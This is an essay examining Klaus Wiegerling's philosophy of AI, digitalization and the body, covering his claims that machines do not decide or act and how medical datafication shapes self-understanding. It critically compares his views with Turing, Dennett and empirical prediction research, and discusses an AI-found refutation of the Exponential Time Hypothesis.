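# Klaus Wiegerling on AI, digitalization and how people understand themselves

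## Who Klaus Wiegerling is and the ideas he starts from

Klaus Wiegerling (born 1954) is a German philosopher of technology and media. In 2013 he joined the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, which studies the likely effects of new technologies on society. His main concern is how computers affect human self-understanding (*Selbstverständnis*), the picture people have of what they are, which also guides how they judge and act. He thinks that artificial intelligence and digitalization can change this picture even where the machines fall well short of what people say about them. That is why he gives so much attention to words like "autonomous" and "decide", which he thinks do not fit machines, and to the human body, which people may come to see as one more machine to adjust.

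### Career and books

Wiegerling came to computers fairly late. He studied philosophy, comparative literature and folklore in Mainz, took his doctorate in 1983 with a thesis on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and then worked freelance for years. In 1989 he headed the literature office of Rhineland-Palatinate, according to his RelBib library record, *Wiegerling, Klaus 1954-*. His university career began only after 2001, when he completed his habilitation (the German qualification for a professorship) at Kaiserslautern and went to the University of Stuttgart. The other dates come from the author's note in Wiegerling and Heil (2019), *Ethische Dimensionen der Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen*, a paper on digital health care he wrote with an ITAS colleague, Reinhard Heil.

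At Stuttgart he worked in Nexus, a large research project on context-aware computing. A context-aware system detects where its users are and what they are doing, and adjusts its service accordingly. A simple example would be a phone that mutes itself in a concert hall. *Veröffentlichungen*, the philosopher Christoph Hubig's list of publications, gives the project's subtitle as "environment models for mobile context-aware systems". The computer needs a stored model of its surroundings before it can adapt to them.

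Wiegerling also took part in this research himself. *Bibliographie (Philosophie/Wissenschaft)* (Wiegerling, 2013) lists two project reports from 2006 with long, mixed teams of authors, one on consistency in Nexus and one on how to model mobility. His chapter in a 2005 Nexus report moves from the problem of context to the "user stereotype". The stereotype is a difficulty for such systems because a program that guesses what somebody wants has to rely on what people of that sort usually want, and the actual user may have other reasons.

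His best-known books also move from media to bodies to computers. *Medienethik* (1998) introduces the ethics of media and later appeared in Korean and Russian editions. *Leib und Körper* (2008), which he wrote with the psychiatrist Joachim Küchenhoff for a series of dialogues between philosophy and psychology, is about the two senses in which people have a body. *Philosophie intelligenter Welten* (2011) is about intelligent environments, the subject of his Stuttgart years. These are surroundings with built-in networked computers that sense what people do and adapt to it.

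### Experience from the inside

Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, the study of experience as it is for the person who has it. A physicist can describe a melody as a series of pressure waves that reach the ear one after another, yet people hear a tune. Husserl's explanation was that a listener holds on to the notes just gone (retention) and anticipates the ones about to come (protention). A microphone would pick up neither, but phenomenologists do not consider this a fault in physics. They think that the first-person view has its own subject matter, which somebody has to describe with care. Wiegerling's 2024 article *Technische Autonomie und das Problem der Widerständigkeit* (technical autonomy and the problem of resistance) still relies on Husserl's explanation.

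Wiegerling's doctoral thesis dealt with a narrower point in Husserl, the notion of potentiality. Potentialities are possibilities that the course of experience itself suggests. Someone who sees the front of a house expects a back, probably with windows. The back could also be made of cheese, but only in the sense that this involves no contradiction, since nothing in experience suggests it.

Husserl's other relevant notion is the lifeworld, the familiar world of stairs, neighbours and the way to work that people take for granted before they have any theory about it. Science presupposes it, since even a laboratory needs someone who walks in and reads the dial. *Vorträge Philosophie*, a list of Wiegerling's talks, includes an early lecture series on the lifeworld as a problem for social work, given at a college in Emden in the winter of 1984/85, with a case study of the world of a mentally ill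 person. This may be why he keeps returning, in his writing on computers, to the fear that people could lose their hold on a shared world.

The distinction he uses most is between two German words for the body. *Leib*, the lived body, is the body as a person feels and lives it from within. *Körper*, the physical body, is the body as others can observe, measure and treat it. A patient with a fever shivers and feels heavy in every limb, while anyone can read 39.4 degrees on the thermometer. These are two ways of knowing about the same body, and they don't always match, since people can feel dreadful with normal readings or fine with dangerous blood pressure.

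Wiegerling and Heil add that culture shapes the lived body. People feel shame in the body, for example, but learn from others what to be ashamed of. Wiegerling discusses shame in connection with care robots. He writes that many Germans fear such robots would isolate people in need of care, whereas people in Japan would rather have a machine than another person wash them in intimate places. He gives no source for these sweeping claims about the two countries. Still, the comparison shows why he would not accept readings from a thermometer, or any set of instruments, as a full account of what it is like to be looked after.

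### Datafication and technology assessment

Datafication means turning things, people and events into data that computers can store, link and calculate with. For example, a sensor in a fitness wristband measures the wearer's pulse at intervals. Software stores the values as a row of numbers and links them to hours of sleep and steps walked. It then treats the wearer as a case of a type, comparing the row with those of many other wearers to work out whether the pulse is unusual for a person of this age and habits.

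This last point matters most to Wiegerling. He holds that scientific and technical methods capture types, but never a single event as someone lives through it at a particular time and place. He and Heil quote an old Latin maxim that there is no science of individual things. They credit measuring and imaging systems with enormous successes in medicine, but object to the world view that to be is to be computed. They borrow this formula, *esse est computari*, from the philosopher Rafael Capurro, with whom Wiegerling had edited a book on information ethics in 1995. Capurro adapted it from George Berkeley, who said in the eighteenth century that to be is to be perceived. Wiegerling argues that people who believe Capurro's formula marginalize experiences that can't be calculated, or refuse to call them real.

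Wiegerling has spent part of his working life advising on policy. Technology assessment is research into the likely consequences of technologies, done to advise politicians and the public. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has its own office for this, and Armin Grunwald headed both that office and ITAS. Grunwald argues in *Technik und Politikberatung* that philosophers can contribute more than ethics to this work, because they can also clarify what people are talking about, criticize it and interpret what it means to them.

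In 2014 Wiegerling published an article on technical assistance and care systems for an ageing population, under the title "relief versus *Entmündigung*". *Entmündigung* means being deprived of the standing to decide one's own affairs. His ITAS colleague Bettina-Johanna Krings replied in the same journal with *Technische Assistenz- und Pflegesysteme in Zeiten des demografischen Wandels* (Krings 2014). She wanted to look at the same systems as a social scientist, not to refute him.

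He also counts more things as consequences of a technology than an engineer might. *Handbuch Technikphilosophie* (Gutmann, Wiegerling and Rathgeber, 2024) collects some forty chapters on the philosophy of technology. In the introduction, Gutmann and Wiegerling point out that the hopes and visions people attach to a technology have their own effects, whatever the devices can do. These effects are mainly psychological, and they reach people's self-understanding. On this view, an assessment that waits for the finished product misses effects that have already occurred. Perhaps drawing on Wiegerling's time in Stuttgart, the introduction adds that philosophers in technical projects can help design the system as well as flag conflicts, for instance by applying their knowledge of the logic of time.

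### When the interface disappears

An interface is where a person and a machine interact, such as a switch, a keyboard or a screen. In 2008 Wiegerling gave a conference paper on the loss of the interface in "ambient intelligence", computing that engineers build into the surroundings; "ubiquitous computing" means much the same. He links this loss to what people think they are through the idea of *Widerständigkeit*, roughly the resistance that things, other people and one's own body put up against what one wants.

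Wiegerling (2021) sets out the idea of resistance at length in *Exposition einer Theorie der Widerständigkeit* (outline of a theory of resistance). Resistance in his sense depends on what someone is trying to do and is able to do, so it is not a fixed property of a thing, like being solid or liquid. A large stone in the road is a serious obstacle to a car but hardly one to a tank, and water hurts an untrained diver but barely slows a good one. Nor can anyone specify resistance in advance. Wiegerling returns here to the subject of his thesis and says explicitly that resistance is not a potentiality in Husserl's sense, because nothing in the experience so far points to the form it will take. For example, someone may reach for a thing and find that their arm has gone to sleep and their fingers will not close on it.

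The world's resistance to people's wishes matters a great deal to Wiegerling because he thinks people learn and become aware of themselves when things do not go as they wish. Here he follows the idealist philosopher J. G. Fichte, for whom the self is what meets and withstands the resistance of what is not itself. Wiegerling also holds that what human beings are depends on the relations in which they stand. Together, these views lead to his worry about computers, because changing how the world resists people also changes what they can take themselves to be.

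All technology reduces resistance, and Wiegerling says this is what justifies it. A plane, for example, makes wood easier for a joiner to work. People also stop noticing good tools; Martin Heidegger observed in 1927 that people notice a tool mainly when it fails them. Intelligent environments would raise little new to discuss if they did no more than this.

Wiegerling sees the difference in when the help comes. The joiner has already felt the wood's resistance and will feel it again once the blade is blunt. A system that runs without an operator is meant to remove obstacles before they arise and before anyone could perceive them. Its designers even hope to register wishes that people will only have later. The people it serves therefore never find out that there was an obstacle or that something removed it. Wiegerling argues that people can neither check nor steer what they cannot perceive,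 and that along with the resistance they lose knowledge, skill and eventually their say in what happens. He compares the result to *Schlaraffenland*, the land of plenty in German folklore where roast pigeons fly into people's mouths. He denies that this is a realm of freedom, since nobody there needs the inhabitants to take part in anything.

Wiegerling also writes of a loss of reality, by which he means that a person's experiences stop connecting with one another. A single, temporary error, such as a drunk thinking that the floor is swaying, doesn't count. He warns that hidden technology can lead to this loss, and even to mental illness, if people can no longer tell levels of reality apart. This is the boldest step in his argument, but he supports it only with a reference to his 2011 book and gives no cases.

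Wiegerling's everyday examples are milder: people who rely on satellite navigation may lose some of their sense of direction, and calculators can weaken mental arithmetic. Both are plausible, and they support the claim that a skill fades when a machine takes over the exercise. They give little support to the claim that people stop noticing the machine, because a satnav has a screen and a voice, and everyone who uses a calculator knows they are using one. Better examples would be a building that sets its own heat and light, or a news feed that has dropped most of the posts before the reader opens it. Even people who have stopped noticing the machine may not have changed their minds about what a human being is. Whether they have is a separate, empirical question that a definition of resistance cannot settle.

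Wiegerling also considers the support that people get from things and from each other, such as a handrail, a family or a useful instrument. He calls it *Widerhalt*, a term he takes from the philosopher Otto Friedrich Bollnow. A mother who holds a toddler's hand gives support and resistance at once. Help as such therefore cannot be the problem, and he is more troubled by help that people can no longer refuse. In the 2024 article he writes that no one can steer networked systems directly any more. Even experts can intervene only here and there, and people who opt out lose information and opportunities to act, and become isolated.

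### Which of his texts are about AI

Wiegerling published most of these ideas before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His essay on why machines do not think, act or decide for us appeared in 2018, the health-care paper with Heil in 2019 and the theory of resistance in 2021. He mentions ChatGPT in the first sentence of the 2024 article, which he submitted in July 2023, but mainly to set it aside. He regards the chatbot as a consistent continuation of existing research and technical autonomy as the more basic question.

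Engineers call a system autonomous when it carries out tasks without step-by-step human control. Wiegerling thinks that calling it autonomous in the human sense would add another humiliation to those humans have already suffered: Copernicus moved them out of the centre of the universe, Darwin questioned their special descent, Freud questioned their mastery of their own minds, and brain researchers questioned their will. He considers this latest humiliation undeserved. But he thinks the confused use of a word is worth philosophers' attention, because it can become accepted and then have real social effects.

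In the handbook of the same year, his chapters cover ubiquitous computing and, with Arne Manzeschke, implants and prostheses. Other authors wrote the chapters on AI, machine learning and technical autonomy. He is mainly a philosopher of intelligent environments and autonomous systems, and he turned to language models late and only briefly. He means his arguments to hold for computing in principle, not for the machines of a particular year, so their age alone does not count against them. But he formed nearly all of them before the present language models existed, and all of them before the AI agents of 2026.

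## Whether machines think, act and decide

Wiegerling argues in his 2018 essay, *Warum Maschinen nicht für uns denken, handeln und entscheiden*, that machines do not think, act or decide for us. A year later, he and Heil wrote that autonomous systems do none of these things, even when their operations look like actions. In their view, the systems deliver results, which people accept as decisions.

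One of their hospital examples concerns prognosis systems, which developers have built to calculate how likely a seriously ill patient is to die within a certain time. The result is meant to help staff decide when to move the patient from curative to palliative care, which is cheaper. If the program returns 83 percent, that number has no effect until someone has set a threshold for the move or a doctor has signed the form. On Wiegerling's account, that person made the decision, and problems begin when everyone involved believes that the system made it.

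So Wiegerling's thesis is half about people and half about machines. In *Wer sind die Roboter?*, the introduction to the volume containing the essay, Zöllner reports that Wiegerling wanted to look at how a society brings machines into use as well as at the machines themselves. For the half about machines, Wiegerling needs an account of what deciding is.

### What he thinks deciding requires

In his 2024 article on technical autonomy, Wiegerling starts with the word "autonomy", which comes from political philosophy and means making one's own laws. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant made it a basis of ethics, arguing that a moral being can make laws meant to hold for everyone and then submit to them itself. Wiegerling calls this strong autonomy. A machine would have it only if its own actions affected it, others could hold it accountable and it pursued purposes of its own. He concedes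 that people would then have no reason not to treat it as one of themselves. But it would no longer be a tool, and he wonders why it should keep helping people whose wishes conflicted with its own.

Weak autonomy means voluntarily following rules that someone else has set. All software follows rules, so the question is whether it does so voluntarily. For Wiegerling, this requires insight into the rule, and therefore a self that can recognize the insight as its own. It also requires the ability to refrain from acting. He considers that a computer might seem to act voluntarily when it changes its rules because the data have changed, much as a player may have to switch levels to solve a problem in a computer game, or when it uses a random generator to start a new chain of steps. He doubts that either has anything to do with acting voluntarily.

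Wiegerling writes that a system can try various methods on a problem but can't drop the problem because it finds it superfluous. He also writes that a technology would be autonomous only once it refused to serve. Chatbots now regularly refuse requests. If someone asks for help with a poison, a chatbot will probably decline, often with reasons. Wiegerling could reply that a company trained it to decline, so the refusal serves the company's purpose, like a cash machine that rejects a wrong PIN. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the test from whether a machine refuses to where its purposes came from, and people did not invent all of their own purposes either.

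Wiegerling answers that last point by drawing on Kant. Nature and upbringing shape people, he argues, but people can also act on ideas such as justice and begin something that their past did not determine. A psychologist may explain afterwards why someone was inclined to act as they did. Wiegerling thinks this leaves out the moment when the person stopped deliberating and decided, perhaps against their own character. His claim is metaphysical, and nobody could confirm it by observing people or machines.

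Wiegerling distinguishes acting from merely behaving by three criteria from the philosopher Peter Janich. Someone who acts bears responsibility for the consequences, sets their own purposes and chooses the means rationally. Wiegerling accepts that machines can choose the means, since people set the goal and the system finds the way, but he denies that machines have purposes. He also asks how anyone would hold a robot responsible, perhaps by unscrewing one of its gripper arms.

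Wiegerling says less about thinking. He holds that human thought can go beyond the experience it starts from and produce something historically new. An AI can make pictures in van Gogh's style out of pieces of existing ones, but he thinks it cannot go beyond that style. He compares such pictures to music that Bach put together from his own existing material for a single Sunday service, and says it is rightly almost never performed. The comparison is unfortunate, because Bach also built much of the Mass in B minor, which is often performed, out of earlier pieces.

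Wiegerling also thinks that a machine has its mathematics, so to speak, but never realizes that something is true, because that would take self-awareness.

### No free will for people, autonomy for machines

Wiegerling places machine autonomy in a series of humiliations that began with Copernicus, and says it contradicts the previous one, brain researchers' doubt that people have a will of their own. Now an artefact that people built is supposed to be autonomous. The criticism is sharp, but a contradiction requires asserting and denying the same claim, with the words used in the same sense, and Wiegerling names nobody who holds both views.

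Most engineers who call a machine autonomous are making no claim about its will. In *Technikphilosophie im Zeitalter „autonomer Technik“*, their editorial to the journal issue containing the article, Wiegerling and Radinković (2024) use the word in the engineers' sense and add that such technology should ideally learn as it operates. In a loose, almost metaphorical sense, they would even call a car's anti-lock brakes autonomous, at the lowest conceivable level. The editorial also reports the view of another contributor, Bruno Gransche, that human and technical autonomy have little in common besides the word. Gransche would prefer people to say that a system behaves *like* a human being in certain respects. If Gransche is right, someone can call a machine autonomous and deny that humans have free will without contradiction.

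It would be a real contradiction to argue that people can't decide anything because their brains run on cause and effect, and then say that a computer, which also runs on cause and effect, can decide things. Some people may believe this, but neither group needs to.

Wiegerling does not accept the brain researchers' claim. He accuses them of category mistakes and logical contradictions, and refers to his 2008 book with Küchenhoff for the details. A typical category mistake would be to say that a brain decides, when a person does. He objects in much the same way to the claim that machines decide.

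His remark works better as an observation about the public mood. A newspaper reader can pick up both messages over the years without ever comparing them. Together, the messages make people look more mechanical and machines more like persons. Wiegerling offers no evidence that anyone feels humiliated, though. He also doesn't propose banning the word "autonomous", which he and Radinković think would be pointless now that both engineers and philosophers have adopted it.

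### The landing on the Hudson

Wiegerling and Heil take the pilot Chesley Sullenberger as a model for the doctor of the future. On January 15, 2009, birds knocked out both engines of his Airbus shortly after take-off from New York. He landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Wiegerling and Heil expect that in ordinary work the doctor of the future will hardly be able to act against the system. In a crisis, however, the hospital will need someone with experience, tacit knowledge (which people use without being able to spell it out) and the ability to go beyond what the system provides.

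In the 2024 article, Wiegerling uses Aristotle's word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for much the same ability. Phronesis is the sense of what a general rule requires in a particular situation. He argues that machines never acquire it because they reduce a complicated situation to its typical features.

The landing fits this well in one respect. The crew's checklist for losing both engines was written for a plane at high altitude, with time to work through it, and they had about three and a half minutes. Sullenberger had to judge whether he could still reach a runway. But he also relied on automation, and part of his skill lay in knowing which piece of it he needed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, he switched on the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it. This kept the flight computers fully working, and they prevented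 a stall while he held the nose up over the water.

One landing also cannot establish that no machine could ever exercise this kind of judgement, because it is evidence about an exceptional pilot and the automation of 2009. Wiegerling needs that claim, and to support it he has to rely on his argument about types and single events.

### Judging by performance

Alan Turing would have objected to listing inner conditions and then finding that machines lack them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. In its best-known version, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, and has to work out which is which. If questioners can't reliably tell the machine from the person, then in Turing's view it would be unfair to demand more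 of it.

Turing knew the objection that a machine might pass his test without feeling or understanding anything. He replied that people cannot inspect one another's thoughts from the inside either, and that they avoid arguing about it for ever by following "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also discussed Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that a computing machine could not originate anything. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and he doubted that anyone could be sure their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher, a doubt that would also apply to van Gogh.

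*Eine sich irrende KI?* (Schiele and Scholz), an interview with the computer scientist Gregor Schiele, traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a similar standard, that a system behaves in a way a human observer would call intelligent. Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted", but some people, including Wiegerling, still dispute that machines think.

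The American philosopher Daniel Dennett extended this approach from thinking to beliefs and aims. In "True Believers" (1981) he argued that something has beliefs and aims if treating it as a rational agent lets others predict its behaviour reliably and in detail. The standard example is a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Nobody could work out that move from the voltages in its circuits, and reading through the program would take far too long.

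Dennett thought this was more than a manner of speaking. He imagined Martians who can predict the path of every particle on Earth and who watch a woman answer the telephone. They could work out by an enormous calculation that a car will stop outside her house within the hour. A human listener who hears that her husband is bringing the boss home to dinner can predict the same thing with hardly any effort. Martians who had no concept of beliefs and plans would miss a pattern that is really there.

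Wiegerling requires an inner sense of time, a self that accompanies its experiences and the freedom to have done otherwise. He can observe these, at most, in himself. He credits his colleagues with them because of how they talk and behave, so if a machine talks and behaves in the same way, he needs to explain why the same evidence no longer counts. He can't just answer that it is a machine, because the dispute is about whether a machine can have these things. He could say that his colleagues are also built like him, with bodies that get tired and die, and he does mention ageing and mortality. This similarity makes it more likely that they have an inner life like his, but it doesn't show that only bodies of this kind can have one.

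Dennett's standard has its own weakness in that it is too easy to meet. He ascribed very simple beliefs to a thermostat, about as readily as Wiegerling and Radinković count anti-lock brakes as autonomous. Both sides have a scale that starts with simple devices, but Dennett placed human beings further up the same scale, whereas Wiegerling puts them on a different one.

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock takes a position in between. In *Computers Are Not Curious*, Nickl's interview with him for the University of Zurich's news site, Glock defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems flexibly, in ways that nobody has programmed in advance. By this definition a computer can be intelligent, but Glock adds that computers do not pursue goals of their own, at least not yet. Wiegerling would agree that they don't, but he probably wouldn't accept that this could change.

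### Who can answer for the result

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as deciding. Turing and Dennett judge by what a system can do, while Wiegerling looks for someone who could have chosen otherwise and whom others can blame if the decision goes wrong.

Everyday usage does not fully support Wiegerling. A four-year-old who refuses her soup has decided not to eat it, although no court would hold her responsible for anything. Wiegerling could reply that she, unlike a chatbot, is growing into responsibility, but she can already make decisions without it. Companies can be responsible without the self-awareness that he thinks responsibility needs. Courts fine them and make them pay damages, but few people believe that a company has an inner sense of time.

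"Answering for" something can also mean either giving reasons or bearing the consequences. A language model can give reasons, at least to the extent that it produces them on request and often corrects a mistake when someone points it out. But it can't pay damages, lose its licence or lie awake over what it has done. It is even hard to say what exactly would deserve the blame. Wiegerling notes that any computing process must be able to run on another machine, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time.

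Wiegerling's argument here is sound, but it supports less than his title suggests. A bank manager may say that the system decided to refuse a loan, because this is the quickest way to describe and predict what it does, and a judge can still hold the bank liable. Wiegerling fears that people will confuse saying that a machine decided with holding it responsible, and that managers will blame the machine to protect themselves. That may well happen, and it is a reason to watch the managers, but it does not prove that the machine decided nothing.

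### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems settled a famous question in theoretical computer science, a harder test than loans or chess. The question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is met, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^*n* steps. Better methods existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero.

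The hypothesis is false because there is a method whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows. As a made-up example, if the exponent were the square root of *n*, 10,000 variables would need about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. That is still far too many to run in practice, and P versus NP remains open.

OpenAI released its AI's refutation on October 26, according to The New York Times article "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that it came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The AI company Anthropic published its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). In it, the company reports that an internal Claude model found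 the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

Dennett's approach would describe this simply, by saying that the model was looking for a faster algorithm, believed certain things about formulas, presumably gave up some lines of attack and decided to pursue others. Anyone trying to predict its next step would have had to think in these terms, since nobody could have predicted it from the state of the chips. Few human mathematicians could have produced the result, so Turing would hardly have needed his imitation game to credit the model with thinking.

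Applying Wiegerling's criteria to this case goes beyond his own texts, but the result is clear for most of the criteria. The model chose its means. It presumably did not choose its purpose, since a company had built it and set it to work. It bears no responsibility, and if the algorithm had been wrong, Anthropic would have been embarrassed. Wiegerling could accept that the machine added to what people know, because he and Radinković accept that machine learning can extend knowledge. He would probably deny that the model *saw* why the algorithm works.

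His claim about novelty is harder to defend. The result overturned an assumption on which researchers had based many other results, and it is hard to compare that to a picture in someone else's style. Even if the model only recombined known techniques, most human proofs do the same. And if a result became historically new only when people recognized its importance, van Gogh's pictures would hardly have been new while he was alive.

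The machine-checked proof also changes what it means to accept a result. Anyone who accepts the hospital program's 83 percent as a reason to move a patient is trusting the program, its data and whoever chose the threshold. Nobody has to trust OpenAI's model in this way, because anyone with the file can run the checker. Someone who still rejects the theorem has to find fault with the definitions, the axioms or the checker. People do have to make sure that the formal statement is the negation of the hypothesis, which no checker can do. They may also want one of the simpler proofs to understand why the theorem is true.

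But a theorem is true whatever anyone wants, so it isn't a decision, and nobody can be blamed for choosing badly. In the hospital, a proof checker could at most confirm that the program had calculated the 83 percent correctly from its data, and someone would still have to decide whether to move the patient.

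## The lived body, data and seeing oneself as a machine

In the hospital example, someone has to decide what to do about the 83 percent. Wiegerling also thinks that the number leaves out something about the patient, as would any larger set of numbers. Wiegerling (2002) had already taken up this theme in *Der überflüssige Leib* (the superfluous lived body), which discusses the utopias of information and communication technology.

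### What measurements leave out

Wiegerling and Heil argue that nobody will ever turn a human body and its processes completely into data, because people have access to the world only through concepts and from a perspective. A wristband, for example, measures the pulse because somebody thought it worth measuring, and at intervals somebody chose. A blood test would add another perspective, but no number of measurements would give a view independent of any perspective.

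They also mention more practical problems. Instruments miss things, some bodily changes cannot be fully calculated, and statistics from many patients fit any one patient only roughly. They conclude that people will experience health in the gaps between readings, where data-driven medicine cannot reach.

Taken literally, the gaps between readings are a weak basis for the argument. If a signal contains no frequencies above *B* hertz, evenly spaced readings taken more than 2*B* times per second determine the whole curve, including the parts between readings. Real pulse waves meet this condition only approximately, and instruments add noise, but engineers can often make the error too small to matter to a doctor. Also, a patient with a fever feels ill during readings as well as between them.

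"Gaps" is better understood as a metaphor for how things feel, which no number of measurements would supply. Wiegerling (2015) supports this interpretation in *Ermächtigung und Entmündigung* (empowerment and loss of say), where he writes that people never feel something typical, only something particular and their own, which they can no more share than their own death. He also denies that measurements alone determine who is ill. People set the normal range for a vital sign, partly according to what society expects of bodies, and these expectations change. Until recently, he says, a healthy person was one who could drink more or less without limit and had a certain girth.

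This is a good argument against the claim that a data set contains a whole person, but it does not refute the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of information processing. That theory is about what sort of process thinking is, and it can be true without a complete record of the process. A laptop computes even though no log file records everything that happens in it, such as the temperature of every component at every moment.

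To exclude computational minds, Wiegerling would need the further premise that thinking depends on a living body. Many philosophers defend similar views under the name "embodiment", but Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, warns that the term covers more varied views than it seems to. A mild version requires only that a thinking system act in a real environment, which a robot can do. Wolfendale (2024), the book version of the same conversation, discusses a much stronger version, the "real meat" hypothesis, which holds that a thinking robot would need a body very much like a human one, with needs, pleasures and pains. The argument from perspective does not establish the strong version, since a robot's camera also shows the room from one side. Wiegerling would reply that the robot has no experience of the room, but that repeats his earlier argument about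 self-awareness, which the incompleteness of data does not strengthen.

### Whether the doctor sees more

Wiegerling and Heil want patients, doctors and nurses to take a leading part in decisions because only these people can close the gap between data and reality. This is hard to reconcile with their own premise that people have access to the world only from a perspective. The premise applies to doctors too, and a short ward round leaves plenty of gaps in what they know. An incomplete model could still do better than a person who sees only part of the case.

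They do name things that the doctor may know and the system may not, such as the faults of the equipment, the strengths and weaknesses of the staff and the overall impression of the patient. Psychologists have studied whether such knowledge leads to better judgements since the 1950s. William Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula or statistical rule. The mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two did about equally well. Clinicians did relatively worse when the material included an interview, which is a reason for caution about trusting the overall impression.

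The best example for Wiegerling's side comes from Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this line of research. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema once a week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is the kind of single event that Wiegerling thinks types can't capture. Grove's results suggest, however, that clinicians who are free to depart from the formula also do so without such a good reason.

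These studies cover only predictions that researchers can later check, such as whether a patient recovered. A dying patient is a better source than the doctor or the program on what she wants from her last two months and whether a treatment is worth the nausea. So the argument from perspective supports giving patients a say more strongly than it supports letting doctors overrule a prognosis.

### The body as a machine with an owner

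In the 2015 article, Wiegerling writes that the picture of the body as a machine already affects how people think about human beings, inside and outside science, whether or not it is true. His forecast about how people will understand themselves therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone succeeds in turning a person into data.

The change begins with preventive medicine, which requires doctors to monitor people who are still well. Wearables make this possible by connecting health care with how people eat, sleep and move, and implants extend the monitoring inside the body. Wiegerling imagines an implant that reports a fault to a specialist, or to a control system outside the body, which corrects it before the person notices. This is another example of the hidden help that worries him. Wiegerling and Heil expect that people will then experience the lived body as something external, and will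 be what their devices show them instead of what they feel. They refer to *Leib und Körper*, by Küchenhoff and Wiegerling (2008), for the underlying shift from lived to physical body.

At this stage people see their bodies as an apparatus that can be adjusted, repaired or extended at any time and that needs more frequent maintenance as they age. Health, once understood as the absence of illness, becomes a potential that people can always improve in order to perform as well as possible at work and in private life. Wiegerling sees this even in discussions of work-life balance, which he considers disguised discussions of performance.

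Illness then looks like missed maintenance. Wiegerling and Heil think people who neglect prevention won't be able to count on leniency when they fall ill. However, they expect society to withhold advantages from such people more often than it punishes them. For example, an insurer might pay a bonus only to customers who walk 10,000 steps a day.

Some of these ideas are much older than the wristband. Julien Offray de La Mettrie published *L'homme machine* in 1747, and Wiegerling, following the philosopher Gernot Böhme, traces people's estrangement from their own bodies back to Descartes. He claims only that this estrangement will increase. Seeing the body as a machine can also excuse people, since nobody blames a patient for a worn-out heart valve. Blame requires an owner who failed to maintain the machine, and people who maintain a machine don't usually conclude that they are machines themselves.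 Wiegerling and Heil leave little room for such an owner. They write that the core of the lived body would shrink to whatever allows people to ascribe a body to themselves at all.

They use Capurro's phrase *esse est computari* (to be is to be computed) for the outlook behind all this. As a claim about what exists, it is false if anything escapes calculation, and they think they have shown that something does. But they also expect it to become largely true, which is consistent only if the phrase also describes how institutions behave. For example, an insurer that pays only for complaints with an abnormal test result treats exhaustion without one as if it did not exist, even if none of its employees would say so.

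Berkeley held that tables and trees exist by being perceived, but that minds exist by perceiving. If people apply Capurro's formula to human beings, they lose the claim about minds, which Wiegerling wants to keep.

Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher in Heidelberg, gives a similar warning in *Verteidigung des Menschen* (2020; in defence of the human being). He fears that people who think of themselves as products of their genes, neurons and algorithms will give up the belief in their own freedom, which they need to deal with problems like the ecological crisis. Fuchs also claims that thinking is a function of living organisms, and that algorithms cannot reproduce the processes of these organisms even in principle. This claim would supply the premise missing from the argument about gaps, but he has to defend it separately. Tobias Friesen cites Fuchs as someone who describes digital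 life as disembodiment, and argues that the lived body plays a productive part in digital life too, for instance in how people use smartphones and social networks.

### Telling one's life against the data

Wiegerling's other forecast, which seems to be the opposite, is that people will increasingly describe themselves by what their data leave out. In the words of the 2019 paper, "I" am, so to speak, the difference from the objective description of my physical condition. For instance, a woman whose watch scores her sleep at 41 out of 100 might tell a friend that she stayed up until four with her sister, for the first time in years, and felt wonderful.

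In the 2015 article, Wiegerling bases this on the philosopher Wilhelm Schapp, who described human beings as entangled in stories. On this view, a story is hard to capture in general concepts. People use their stories to show where they stand in relation to a norm, and others can recognize this or refuse to. Wiegerling mentions that psychotherapy helps patients by letting them see themselves as a case, although people also suffer when others see them only as a case.

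The second forecast limits the first but doesn't contradict it, if the body is the machine and the storyteller is its owner. Wiegerling expects the second to hold as long as people are organic beings who age, with the experience of being different remaining part of how they understand themselves. He thinks even people with technically upgraded bodies could not cast those bodies off or fully understand them, and would remain vulnerable and mortal. He does worry that implants could weaken the sense of being an individual, because technicians adjust them to a person but don't make them individually.

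But together the two forecasts are hard to refute, because a runner who trusts her watch more than her legs confirms one and a runner who gets angry at the watch confirms the other. To make them testable, Wiegerling would have to say who will react in which way. He could predict, for example, that people with implants will tell fewer stories of this sort than people with wristbands.

His account of the self also relies too much on negation. He writes that people define their own position only by what it is not, but someone who says "I'm a nurse, like my mother" defines theirs by a similarity. And people whose readings exactly match how well they feel haven't lost themselves.

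### Step counts and sleep scores

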